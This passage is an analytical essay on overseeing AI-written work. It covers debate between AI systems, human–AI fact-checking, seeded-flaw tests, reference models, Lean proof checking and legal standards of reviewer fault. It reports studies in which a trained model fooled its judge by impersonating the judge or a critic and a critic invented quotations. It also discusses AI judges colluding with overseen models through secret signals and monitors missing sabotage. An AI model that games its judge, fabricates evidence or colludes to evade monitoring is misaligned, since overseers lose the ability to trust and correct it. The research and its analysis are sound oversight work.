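The method depends on the problem splitting neatly. If a clause on page 12 is harmful only in combination with one on page 3,100, some copy of Hugh has to think of comparing them. It is also uncertain whether any number of non-experts can do an expert's work. Christiano acknowledged that the construction had plenty of problems and didn't know whether an AI built this way would be as capable as one built without the restriction.

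### How debate is meant to work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Shah and colleagues illustrate the method with a long legal contract. With some invented details, it would go like this:

1. An AI writes a contract of several thousand pages. A clause on page 2,310 lets the supplier cancel without notice, which the client did not want.
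2. A second copy of the AI searches the contract for flaws. The developer rewards it for convincing the judge that it has found one.
3. This critic points to the clause and explains the problem.
4. The first AI replies that another clause requires 90 days' notice. The critic answers that the other clause applies only to the buyer.
5. The judge reads the few lines in dispute and decides who is right.

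The critic, which is as capable as the author, searches the contract so the judge doesn't have to. The developer trains both copies on the judge's decisions, so an AI that hides flaws should tend to lose. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The judge also has to wait until the debaters have run out of useful replies. In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before Bob's reply would have chosen Alaska.

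A debate can be short because it follows a single line. If a question raises ten points, each with ten possible replies and ten answers to each reply, a full examination would cover 1,000 lines of argument. Irving and colleagues reason that a skilled debater will choose its best line, so if that one fails, the others probably would too.

### What the theorems assume

The case for debate is partly mathematical. Let H be the judge's procedure, q the question, x the first AI's answer and y the critic's objection. The first AI can win if

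∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

The formula means that there is an answer x that the judge accepts whatever objection y the critic raises. More rounds add more replies to the formula. Irving and colleagues showed that, with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an astronomically long time. Without a critic, the same judge can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

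For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. Bob makes her give a separate count for each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong count and makes her split that range in half too, and they repeat this until a single number remains. This takes at most 20 splits, and the judge then only has to check whether that number is prime.

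Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one alleged error. For a computation with m steps, the judge needs at most about log₂ m + 3 bits of information. That is roughly 23 bits for a million steps, most of which are used to identify the step Bob points to.

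These strong results depend on demanding assumptions. In both papers, the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, the judge follows a fixed procedure without error, and the question has an exact answer. A lawyer deciding whether a clause suits a client is in a very different position. Irving and colleagues describe the mathematics as only an analogy.

Later theorists have weakened some of the assumptions. Shah and colleagues describe a version in which an honest debater with limited computing power can still defeat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. They also describe an unsolved problem called *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller ones. Only one of these is false, and neither debater knows which. If there are 1,000 smaller claims and the honest debater can only guess, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking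 the false one.

A debater may be able to mislead a judge without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites work showing that language models can use evidence to manipulate people's beliefs without relying on directly false claims. A judge who checks only whether one disputed line is true could miss this manipulation.

### Whether debate works in practice

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people with no expertise in the subject. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

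Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read the debates. In a comparison condition, a single AI argued for one statement, which might be the false one, and accuracy did not improve. Debate clearly did better, but random guessing would score 50%, and people who read the debates were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

When AI models judged debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% without debate to 90% with it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

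The debaters in that study had no special training in debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge worked without a critic, the model learned to fool it. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of the model's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

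With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap, though the gap was only 4.7 points. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps working is safer.

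The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early tests it won almost every exchange by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. It invented quotations when the judge was weakened. Kenton and colleagues expect such exploitation unless developers restrain the critic. They limited its criticisms to 150 words, which worked but left it less room to explain a subtle error.

A less combative method may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check, which improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but every method succeeded less often as the AI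 grew stronger.

Carro's and Kenton's teams both needed questions with known answers to score the judges. Their results therefore don't show how well debate works on the questions researchers most want to use it for, where nobody has the answer.

### Help with checking facts

AI can also help a reviewer without arguing. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited people online to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the agreement among its answers as a measure of its confidence.

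The AI was more accurate overall. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3%. Having people judge those sentences and the AI judge the rest worked better than using either alone.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with a majority vote of people on the 280 sentences | 89.3% |
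| The same, with people shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The researchers also varied how much of the AI's work people could see. On the 280 difficult sentences, individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations from web pages raised this to 73.3%. The other forms of help made no significant difference. These included a short debate, in which one write-up argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it wasn't.

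Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence made them rely on the AI too much, a form of automation bias. They scored about 85% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong. Showing people only the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

The benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, individuals without help scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Evidence no longer improved their results on the difficult ones, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made their results worse. Practice may also explain some of the gain in the table's last row, because the people who saw the evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds, while the unassisted ratings in the row above came from the first round.

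A rule that gives the hypothetical reviewer an AI assistant would have to specify what the assistant displays. Two equally careful reviewers using the same AI could have different detection rates if one sees a verdict and the other sees only sources.

The study covers flaws that people can find, because careful human raters supplied the correct answers. It shows how to help ordinary reviewers approach the level of better ones, but it can't show whether the same help would work on a flaw that even the careful raters would miss.

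### Biased judges and AI judges

Debate turns a hard question into an easier one, but people also get easy questions wrong. Irving and colleagues worried that if one debater opened with a falsehood the judge already believed, nothing the other said would help. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right.

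Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, training them, and giving more weight to the better ones. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. With weighted voting among several people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting did not significantly help AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that AI judges' errors are often strongly correlated.

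Shah and colleagues propose modelling people's biases and correcting for them automatically. This is like adjusting the reading of a scale that always shows two kilograms too much. To discover the error, someone must know the true weight of a few objects, and then assume that the scale is off by the same amount for objects of unknown weight. That assumption is the risky step for oversight, because people's biases may change when the questions become harder.

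Human judges are also expensive. Albanie expects good amplified oversight to be "extraordinarily expensive", so Shah and colleagues want cheaper AI judges to handle most cases. This seems to bring back the original problem, since people would be trusting one AI because another approved it. A misaligned judge could also collude with the model it oversees by letting bad outputs through.

Shah and colleagues' main replies are that developers can use the previous generation of AI as the judge, once they have aligned it, and that they can test a judge with realistic artificial examples of bad behaviour. A colluding judge has to let the bad behaviour through almost every time, because if it flags even half the cases, developers will probably notice.

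Shah and colleagues recognise that neither reply is complete. The older model may be less trustworthy than its developers believe. A test can miss collusion if the judge responds to a secret signal that appears in real outputs but not in the artificial ones. Rewording outputs before the judge sees them might remove such signals.

Both replies are also better suited to a dishonest judge than to an outmatched one. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model being judged had learned to fool the judge, so no collusion was needed. A critic helped, but that judge and model were fairly similar. Kenton and colleagues warn that people overseeing superhuman AI may fail in different ways, but add that in practice developers may have each generation of AI judge the next.

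Jain and colleagues also argue for keeping people involved because human answers to questions about what people want are more accurate by definition. A reader who commented on a summary by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues disagreed, because people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own earlier answers. Unlimited reflection is supposed to resolve such conflicts, but two people could reflect forever and still disagree, and the definition of the ideal overseer doesn't specify whose conclusion would count.

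### A limited fiction and an unlimited one

The ideal overseer is an ordinary person with human values but unlimited understanding. Patent law's skilled person, by contrast, is superhuman only in how much they have read. Human experts can therefore testify about what the skilled person would have thought, but not about what the ideal overseer would have concluded.

The ideal overseer would find almost any flaw that the AI had enough information to recognise. By that standard, a human reviewer who missed such a flaw would be at fault whether 97 out of 100 competent people would have found it or only two. Like any standard set at the AI's own level, it could not separate careful reviewers from careless ones. A test of blame needs a limit on the reviewer's insight, like the one patent law deliberately sets for the skilled person.

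Even if the ideal is not a pass mark, a regulator can't fairly blame reviewers just for falling furthest short of it, because that distance depends on the flaws as well as on the reviewer. A careful reviewer who catches 30% of very difficult flaws is further from the ideal than a careless one who catches 60% of easy flaws. To compare them fairly, the regulator would need to know what competent people would have caught in each file, which again requires a limited hypothetical reviewer.

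Researchers avoid this problem by comparing methods on the same questions. Jain and colleagues could conclude that a system scoring 91.3% was better than one scoring 87.7% without expecting anyone to reach 100%. Under the ideal, errors that competent people would miss also count as failures in training, even though researchers can't yet measure all of these errors.

The ideal overseer knows all the AI's reasons and has unlimited time to reflect, so a court would have to restore a real reviewer's limits before using the ideal as a test of blame. The court would consider only the reasons the reviewer could have learned from the tools provided, and allow only as much time for reflection as the job did.

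Debate could make such a test easier to apply because it leaves a record of who pointed out what. If the critic showed a lawyer the cancellation clause and explained it correctly, other lawyers could testify about whether a competent colleague would have agreed with the critic. If the critic never mentioned the clause, the investigation should first look at the company that chose the critic and decided how much of the contract the lawyer had to read.

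Even a clear explanation from the critic would not prove that the lawyer should have decided correctly. Carro and colleagues' participants had the arguments in front of them and chose correctly only 57.6% of the time. They were not experts, and lawyers might do much better with a contract, but a court would need evidence of that before it treated the lawyer's wrong decision as a fault.

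## Testing what a reviewer could have caught when experts cannot supply the answers

An expert who says how many colleagues would have caught an error is guessing. Investigators can measure this instead by having people or AI systems do the review and counting how many catch it. But someone has to mark their answers, and for some AI-written work no expert can give the right answer. Investigators can get around this by planting flaws themselves, repeating the review with an AI model from the time of the original review, comparing what several reviewers found, or having a computer check the work.

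### Planting flaws

A *seeded flaw* is an error planted to measure how often reviewers find it. The organiser adds flaws to work that seems sound, then gives it to reviewers who have their usual tools and hours but don't know where the flaws are. If they report 28 of 40 planted flaws, the measured detection rate is 70%.

An organiser can test reviewers on a planted flaw without needing an expert to recognise it, because whoever planted the flaw knows where it is. For example, an AI could change one line of a working million-line program so that it fails on a rare input, then run it on that input to prove the failure. The organiser could then mark the reviewers' answers even if no human could find the change by reading the program.

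Small tests give only rough estimates. If each flaw is a separate trial, finding 28 of 40 is consistent with a true rate from about 55% to 82%. If 12 of 20 engineers find the units mistake in the footbridge spreadsheet, the range is about 39% to 78%, so the test can't show whether D reaches a threshold of 50%.

The bigger weakness is that seeded flaws cover only the kinds of error that people or AI models think to plant. Before 2025, nobody setting such a test for cryptographers would have thought of the hidden symmetry that undid HAWK. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced a similar limit when it built a monitor to spot models cheating in its evaluations. AISI estimated how often the monitor missed cheating by running it on examples that staff had identified by hand. Those examples were real rather than planted, but they were probably easier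 to spot than the ones staff had missed. AISI sensibly treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

The result also depends on how carefully someone prepares the flaws. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that one AI monitor missed as little as 0.2% of planted sabotage attempts in a basic test and up to 23% in a harder one. Models under review may also suspect that they are being tested, which would make their behaviour in the test a weaker guide to normal use. AISI (2026) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

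Seeded flaws are most useful before anything goes wrong. The New York DNA laboratory that relied on a "trained analyst" to notice odd results could have given its analysts samples for which the wrong number of people had been entered, then counted how many analysts noticed. After an accident, an investigator has to choose flaws that resemble the one the reviewer missed, and hindsight can affect that choice. For example, an investigator who thinks the footbridge mistake was obvious may plant obvious mistakes.

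### Repeating the review with an old model

An investigator can also repeat the original review with a *reference model*, a fixed, dated AI system used to measure what a review could have found at that date. Some lawyers want patent offices to keep an archive of old models, which would also serve this purpose.

For the footbridge, the investigator would need the original spreadsheet, an exact copy of a model that engineers commonly used that June, and instructions written by someone who doesn't know about the mistake. The investigator mixes the spreadsheet with 20 similar ones and runs the model 50 times on each. If it reports the units mistake in 20 of the 50 runs, its detection rate under those instructions is about 40%. The other spreadsheets reveal false alarms. Without them, a model that warned about units in every file would get a perfect score.

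A single repeat would not be enough, even with human reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Each time, two committees independently judged the same 10% or so of submissions, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Hindsight can contaminate a repeated review in several ways. If the developer has updated the model since June, its training data may include news reports about the accident, and a model with web access can look them up. Hindsight introduced through better prompts is harder to notice. The prompting method in Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for example, made existing models considerably more accurate. An investigator who gives a 2026 model a prompting method from 2028 is therefore testing a review that nobody could have done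 in 2026.

The investigator may also know where to look. Uploading only the sheet with the mistake, or asking the model to "check that the units are consistent", makes the mistake easier to find than it would have been for a reviewer. Running the model until it succeeds and reporting only that run also exaggerates how easy the mistake was to find. The best protection is to decide on the instructions and the number of runs in advance. If the organisation kept records of how its staff used AI in June, the investigator can copy their prompts and settings.

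Even a perfect repeat measures only what the model would have reported. If the engineer would have ignored the warning, the engineer and the model together have a lower detection rate than the model alone.

### Forty-five scientists grade the reviewers

In the study, which appeared in May 2026, Kim and colleagues had three AI models review 82 papers that *Nature* and related journals had already published. To stop the models from finding the answers, the researchers gave them the manuscripts from before peer review and blocked the publishers' websites. But the papers came out between January 2020 and October 2025, so the models could still have learned some of the finished versions, or the published reviews, during training.

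The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading them. They judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was on a scale from 0 to 2, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
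|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

(To pass all three, a criticism needed the top score for significance. The scientists rated significance only for correct criticisms, and evidence only for those that were also at least marginally significant.)

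GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human, but a larger share of its criticisms passed all three tests (p = 0.009). The other two models also scored higher than the best human on this measure, but those differences could be due to chance. All three models beat the worst human.

The AI reviewers may have had an advantage, because the researchers asked each for at most five criticisms but set no limit for humans, who averaged almost nine. A reviewer limited to five points will tend to leave out the trivial ones. The AI criticisms also came in a set format, with quotations as evidence, which probably helped their evidence scores. When two scientists graded the same criticism, they agreed about its significance only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for correctness. On the other hand, newer models have since replaced all three AI reviewers.

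About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing any human reviewer of the paper had written, and 81.8% of these unmatched criticisms were correct. Leading journals had chosen the reviewers, so this suggests that competent people often overlook real problems. Some reviewers may have noticed a problem but thought it too minor to mention, since the scientists gave the top significance score less often to these criticisms than to those a human had also made.

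These figures still don't give a detection rate. The scientists could grade only the criticisms that somebody had made, so nobody knows how many problems each paper contained.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

If two reviewers work independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The formula is

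N ≈ a × b ÷ m

where a and b are the numbers of flaws the two reviewers find, m is the number they both find, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose one reviewer of an AI-written program finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 40, so we can guess that the second finds about half of all flaws. If 30 is about half, the total is about 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). The two lists contain 50 different flaws, which leaves about 10 that neither reviewer found.

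This estimate can be made without a list of the right answers, but someone has to check that the reported flaws are real. If 10 of the flaws on each list were false alarms, and none of these appeared on both lists, the correct estimate would be 30 × 20 ÷ 20 = 30, half the estimate with them included.

Shared blind spots, by contrast, make the estimate too low. Suppose the program has 100 flaws, and neither reviewer can recognise 40 of them. The reviewers could still report 40 and 30, with 20 in common, so the estimate would still be 60. But 50 flaws would remain, not the 10 that the estimate implies, and nobody could tell this from the lists.

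The estimate can be too low even if the reviewers don't share a complete blind spot. Suppose there are 100 flaws, half easy and half hard, and two reviewers each find 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 45, and on average they have 32.5 in common, so the estimated total is about 62. Together they find about 58 different flaws, so they seem nearly finished when more than 40 remain.

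AI reviewers seem particularly prone to this. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. About 21% of these pairs made the same point when both reviewers were AI models, compared with about 3% when both were human. The overlap estimate is 1 divided by this share, so it would be about 5 problems in a typical paper with two AI reviewers and about 30 with two humans.

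The true number is unlikely to be as low as 5, since a single human reviewer raised almost nine points on average. But the comparison exaggerates the difference between people and AI. The five-point limit probably led the models to concentrate on the same major issues. Journals often choose human reviewers for their different expertise, which reduces overlap and makes the human estimate too high. GPT-5.4 also decided which criticisms matched, and in a calibration test it wrongly matched 3.2% of the pairs that differed, a rate about as large as the human overlap. Kim and colleagues corrected for these errors, but the human figure depends heavily on the correction, much more than the AI figure does.

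Their data also allow a more direct check of whether AI reviewers miss the same points. On average, one AI reviewer made 26.9% of the points that the human reviewers made. Three such reviewers would together make about 61% of them (1 − 0.731³) if they missed points independently, but they made 46.3%. This gap could arise because the models all ignored the same trivial points, but it was similar for the human criticisms that passed all three of the scientists' tests. The three AI reviewers together made 59.2% of those, compared with about 74% if their misses had been independent.

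The three models came from different companies, so getting a second opinion from another developer's model does not guarantee independence. Pairing an AI with a person looks more promising, because only about 5% of the pairs of human and AI criticisms matched. Even then, an investigator should normally treat the estimated number of unfound flaws as a minimum, because comparing two reviewers' lists can't reveal a type of flaw that neither reviewer can recognise.

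### Having a computer check a proof

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof if the author, who may be an AI, writes the theorem, its definitions and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the assumptions and earlier steps. Nobody has to read the steps, so a court doesn't have to imagine how well a competent reviewer would have read them.

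This is already useful for proofs that experts struggle to follow. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate before any human seemed to have understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the paper was impossible to read without AI help. A court would learn very little about a reviewer's care from Moshkovitz's chances of spotting a gap in the proof, so it would be fairer to ask whether the reviewer ran the Lean check.

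Checking a formal proof may require unusual equipment. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Someone must still judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. Setting all three to zero solves the equation, so this version is false and nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because Lean will accept its proof.

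A formal proof may also cover less than readers expect. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results that month, and Xena found that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reviewer who assumed the code covered the main result would have approved something that Lean had not checked.

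The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough for any mathematician who knows Lean to read. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, confirms that Anthropic's version requires positive numbers. Asher then used one AI agent to compare intermediate results with the published mathematics and another to check the comparison. Some results differed in scope or wording, but none of the differences was a mathematical error.

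Other statements are much harder to read. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the statement, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. Reviewers can therefore still face a smaller version of the old problem, because they must check a long statement instead of a long proof.

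A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. An AI that translates a faulty argument into Lean may replace it with a sound one. The theorem is then true, but a reviewer who approved the written argument has missed an error.

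### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the field HAWK belongs to. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper describes a new attack for quantum computers, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* that AI models also wrote the formal proofs of the 132 main theorems.

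The attack is aimed at the kind of lattice behind two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. These lattices consist of k structured blocks, each of size n. When k is fixed, the number of operations the attack needs grows as

n^(O(log n))

The O allows for a constant multiplier in the exponent, which may be large. As n increases, the expression grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected the computation needed for an attack to grow.

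A careless reader might ignore the constant and put in n = 256, the value in both standards. Since log₂ 256 is 8, they would get 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ operations, which seems achievable. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, puts the number needed to attack the smallest versions of the standards far above even 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The earlier attacks would need far fewer operations, but even those are far beyond anyone's reach.

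Lean can confirm the theorem but not its relevance to the standards. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, but CIRG points out that ML-KEM and ML-DSA gain security by increasing k while n stays at 256. The day after publication, Ryan (2026) made a similar comparison for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Richard DeMillo notes that some news coverage nevertheless described the result as cracking advanced encryption, and warns that formal correctness doesn't prove that every published claim matches the theorem.

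Suppose a security consultant had read the main theorem that week and told a bank to stop using ML-KEM immediately because the attack had broken it. A court could decide whether the consultant was careless by asking whether a competent cryptographer would have compared the theorem's assumptions with the standard's settings. Ordinary cryptographers can answer that without following Claude's proof, and Ryan's quick response suggests that many would have made the comparison.

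The cost estimate is harder to check. CIRG used AI models to help improve the attack and work out its cost. People tested Anthropic's attack on HAWK by running it, but nobody can run this one to test the estimate. The margin is so large that a modest mistake would not matter, but if a later attack comes much closer to the standards, small mistakes could matter a great deal, and a reviewer would have more reason to check the estimate separately.

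CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but leaves open whether that will make the standards easier to break. The formal proofs cannot settle this, because they establish only how well one attack works and do not rule out a better one. If someone breaks ML-KEM in 2028, the fact that Lean accepted the proofs in 2026 will not show whether the reviewers should have seen the danger. An investigator would have to go back to repeating the review with the models and knowledge available at the time.

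## Ways to set the standard, applied to one missed flaw

An invented case shows why the choice of standard matters. An AI writes the software that controls the pumps and valves at a town's waterworks. In March 2026, a specialist from an inspection firm spends 40 hours reviewing the software and certifies it as safe. In November, two pressure sensors fail within the same second, and a flaw in the code leaves a valve open. The flood injures two workers and ruins a row of shops.

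Suppose blind tests on the original code give the detection rates below, and a miss counts as a fault if the rate is at least 50%.

| Standard | Detection rate | Verdict on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist without tools | 3% | Not at fault |
| Specialist with the ordinary tools of March 2026 | 35% | Not at fault |
| Best model available in March 2026 | 80% | At fault |
| Today's best model | 99% | At fault |
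| Required procedure | Not needed | At fault if the reviewer skipped a required step |
| Liability without fault | Not needed | None; the developer pays |
| Refusal to certify | Needed only roughly | At fault if a competent reviewer would have declined to sign |

Judging the reviewer by today's model gives the same verdict as judging by the best model from March, but it relies on hindsight, because nobody could have run today's model in March. The rise from 80% to 99% reflects AI progress since the review, not how careful the reviewer was. If March's best model had found the flaw only 30% of the time, the miss would have been excusable, but judging by today's model would still count it as a fault.

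The 99% figure does matter for decisions people make now. If another town runs the same software and doesn't recheck it with today's model, an investigator can fairly judge that choice by today's tools.

The 80% figure is the rate for the model alone. If reviewers believed only 60% of its correct warnings, a reviewer using the model would catch the flaw 48% of the time, just below the threshold.

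### A specialist without tools

If the standard is a specialist reading the code unaided, the reviewer isn't liable, because 97 out of 100 of them would have missed the flaw. Other specialists can testify to this, and the inspection firm spends nothing on tools. The injured workers bear the cost, since they can't recover anything from the reviewer.

This standard discourages reviewers from using AI. If a reviewer runs a model and overlooks its warning, a jury may hold the record of that warning against them. A reviewer who never runs the model avoids this risk. Developers can also exploit the standard by making programs longer and more tangled, because an unaided reader would then be expected to find less.

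One defence is Amgen's point that AI gives a person more than ordinary skill. A better defence is that someone has to preserve human skill in case the AI is wrong. But a regulator could do that by testing reviewers without AI once a year while still expecting them to use it at work.

### A specialist with ordinary tools

Negligence law would normally assume that the reviewer has ordinary tools, and several recent writers defend negligence as the main rule for AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents, arguing that these models do so many things that a flexible duty of reasonable care suits them better than specialised rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law has coped with new technology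 before, and that special rules tend to protect big companies and then go out of date. An article on the legal site Lawfare favours negligence because it focuses scrutiny on the people who build and manage AI rather than on technical features of the model.

Other specialists can prove a breach because they use the same tools. But Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that it is hard to say what standard of care applies to software developers. Ramakrishnan cites proposals by Sharma and Choi to give AI developers a professional standard like the one for doctors.

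Slow adoption can keep the ordinary standard low. Suppose a new tool would raise the detection rate from 35% to 70%, and 20% of inspection firms buy it. The average rate is then 42%, which is still below 50%, so a miss is excusable. The average reaches 50% only when about 43% of firms have the tool. Until then, each firm that delays buying it helps keep misses excusable for the others.

Defenders can reply that courts don't have to accept what a trade usually does. In The T.J. Hooper, the court held tug owners liable for not having working radios, even though most tugs didn't carry them. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists factors that courts weigh, including foreseeable risks, the gravity of the harm and the burden of safeguards. Suppose the tool costs $3,000 per review, and a program has a 1% chance of containing a flaw like this one, which would do $5 million of damage.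 Raising the detection rate by 35 percentage points prevents $17,500 of damage on average (0.35 × 0.01 × $5 million). A court could reasonably fault the firm for not buying the tool, even if most of its competitors hadn't.

Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. A jury could find the developer negligent from the malfunction alone, or a court could go further and require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan argues that such extreme behaviour usually means the developer either failed to test properly or knew about the risk.

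That reasoning might help the injured workers sue the software's developer, though a rare double failure is weaker evidence of poor testing than a chatbot that encourages suicide. It shouldn't apply to the reviewer, because the open valve proves that the software had a flaw but not that the flaw was easy to find.

### The best model, or an official one

If the standard is the best model available in March, the reviewer is at fault. An investigator can prove this by running an archived copy of that model on the original code, instead of relying on two paid experts' guesses. The clearest proposals of this kind come from patent law. Gurgula would assume the skilled person has the best model available, and Abbott would have officials choose a standard machine.

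Small firms might not be able to afford the best model. Suppose it costs $40,000 to run on a program of this size, and the inspection firm charges $12,000 for the whole review. The firm would have to raise its prices fourfold or stop reviewing such software. The work would go to a few large firms, and some customers would put off reviews because of the price.

An officially chosen reference model could solve this if the regulator ran it for every applicant at a modest fee. Reviewers would also know in advance what standard they had to meet. But Dickinson warns that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and a company would gain a great deal from having its own model chosen.

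The official model might also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the software, especially if both have the same base model, a risk Bauer also considers. The official model would then miss the flaw, and no one would be at fault under the standard.

Developers could cause the same problem by checking their drafts with the official model. Suppose it can detect 800 of 1,000 flaws. Fixing those makes the software safer but leaves 200 flaws that the model can't detect. Any later accident will come from one of these, so the official detection rate will be close to zero, and the standard would excuse a reviewer who missed a flaw that an ordinary test would have caught. A regulator could make this harder by keeping several models and not announcing which one it will use.

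### A required procedure

A regulator can instead list the steps a review must include and check whether the reviewer took them. Suppose the rules in March required reviewers to simulate every sensor failing alone and every pair of sensors failing together. According to the logs, the reviewer tested all the single failures but only some of the pairs. The reviewer is at fault, even though 65 out of 100 specialists with ordinary tools would also have missed the flaw. If the rules didn't mention pairs, the reviewer is not at fault, and investigators should ask why the regulator left them out.

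An inspector can prove a breach from the records if an outsider can follow them, as US audit rules require. To get compensation, the workers would also have to show that the missing tests would have prevented the flood. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), the court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and an accident of that type happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Skipping the tests fits this rule well, because their purpose was to find combined failures.

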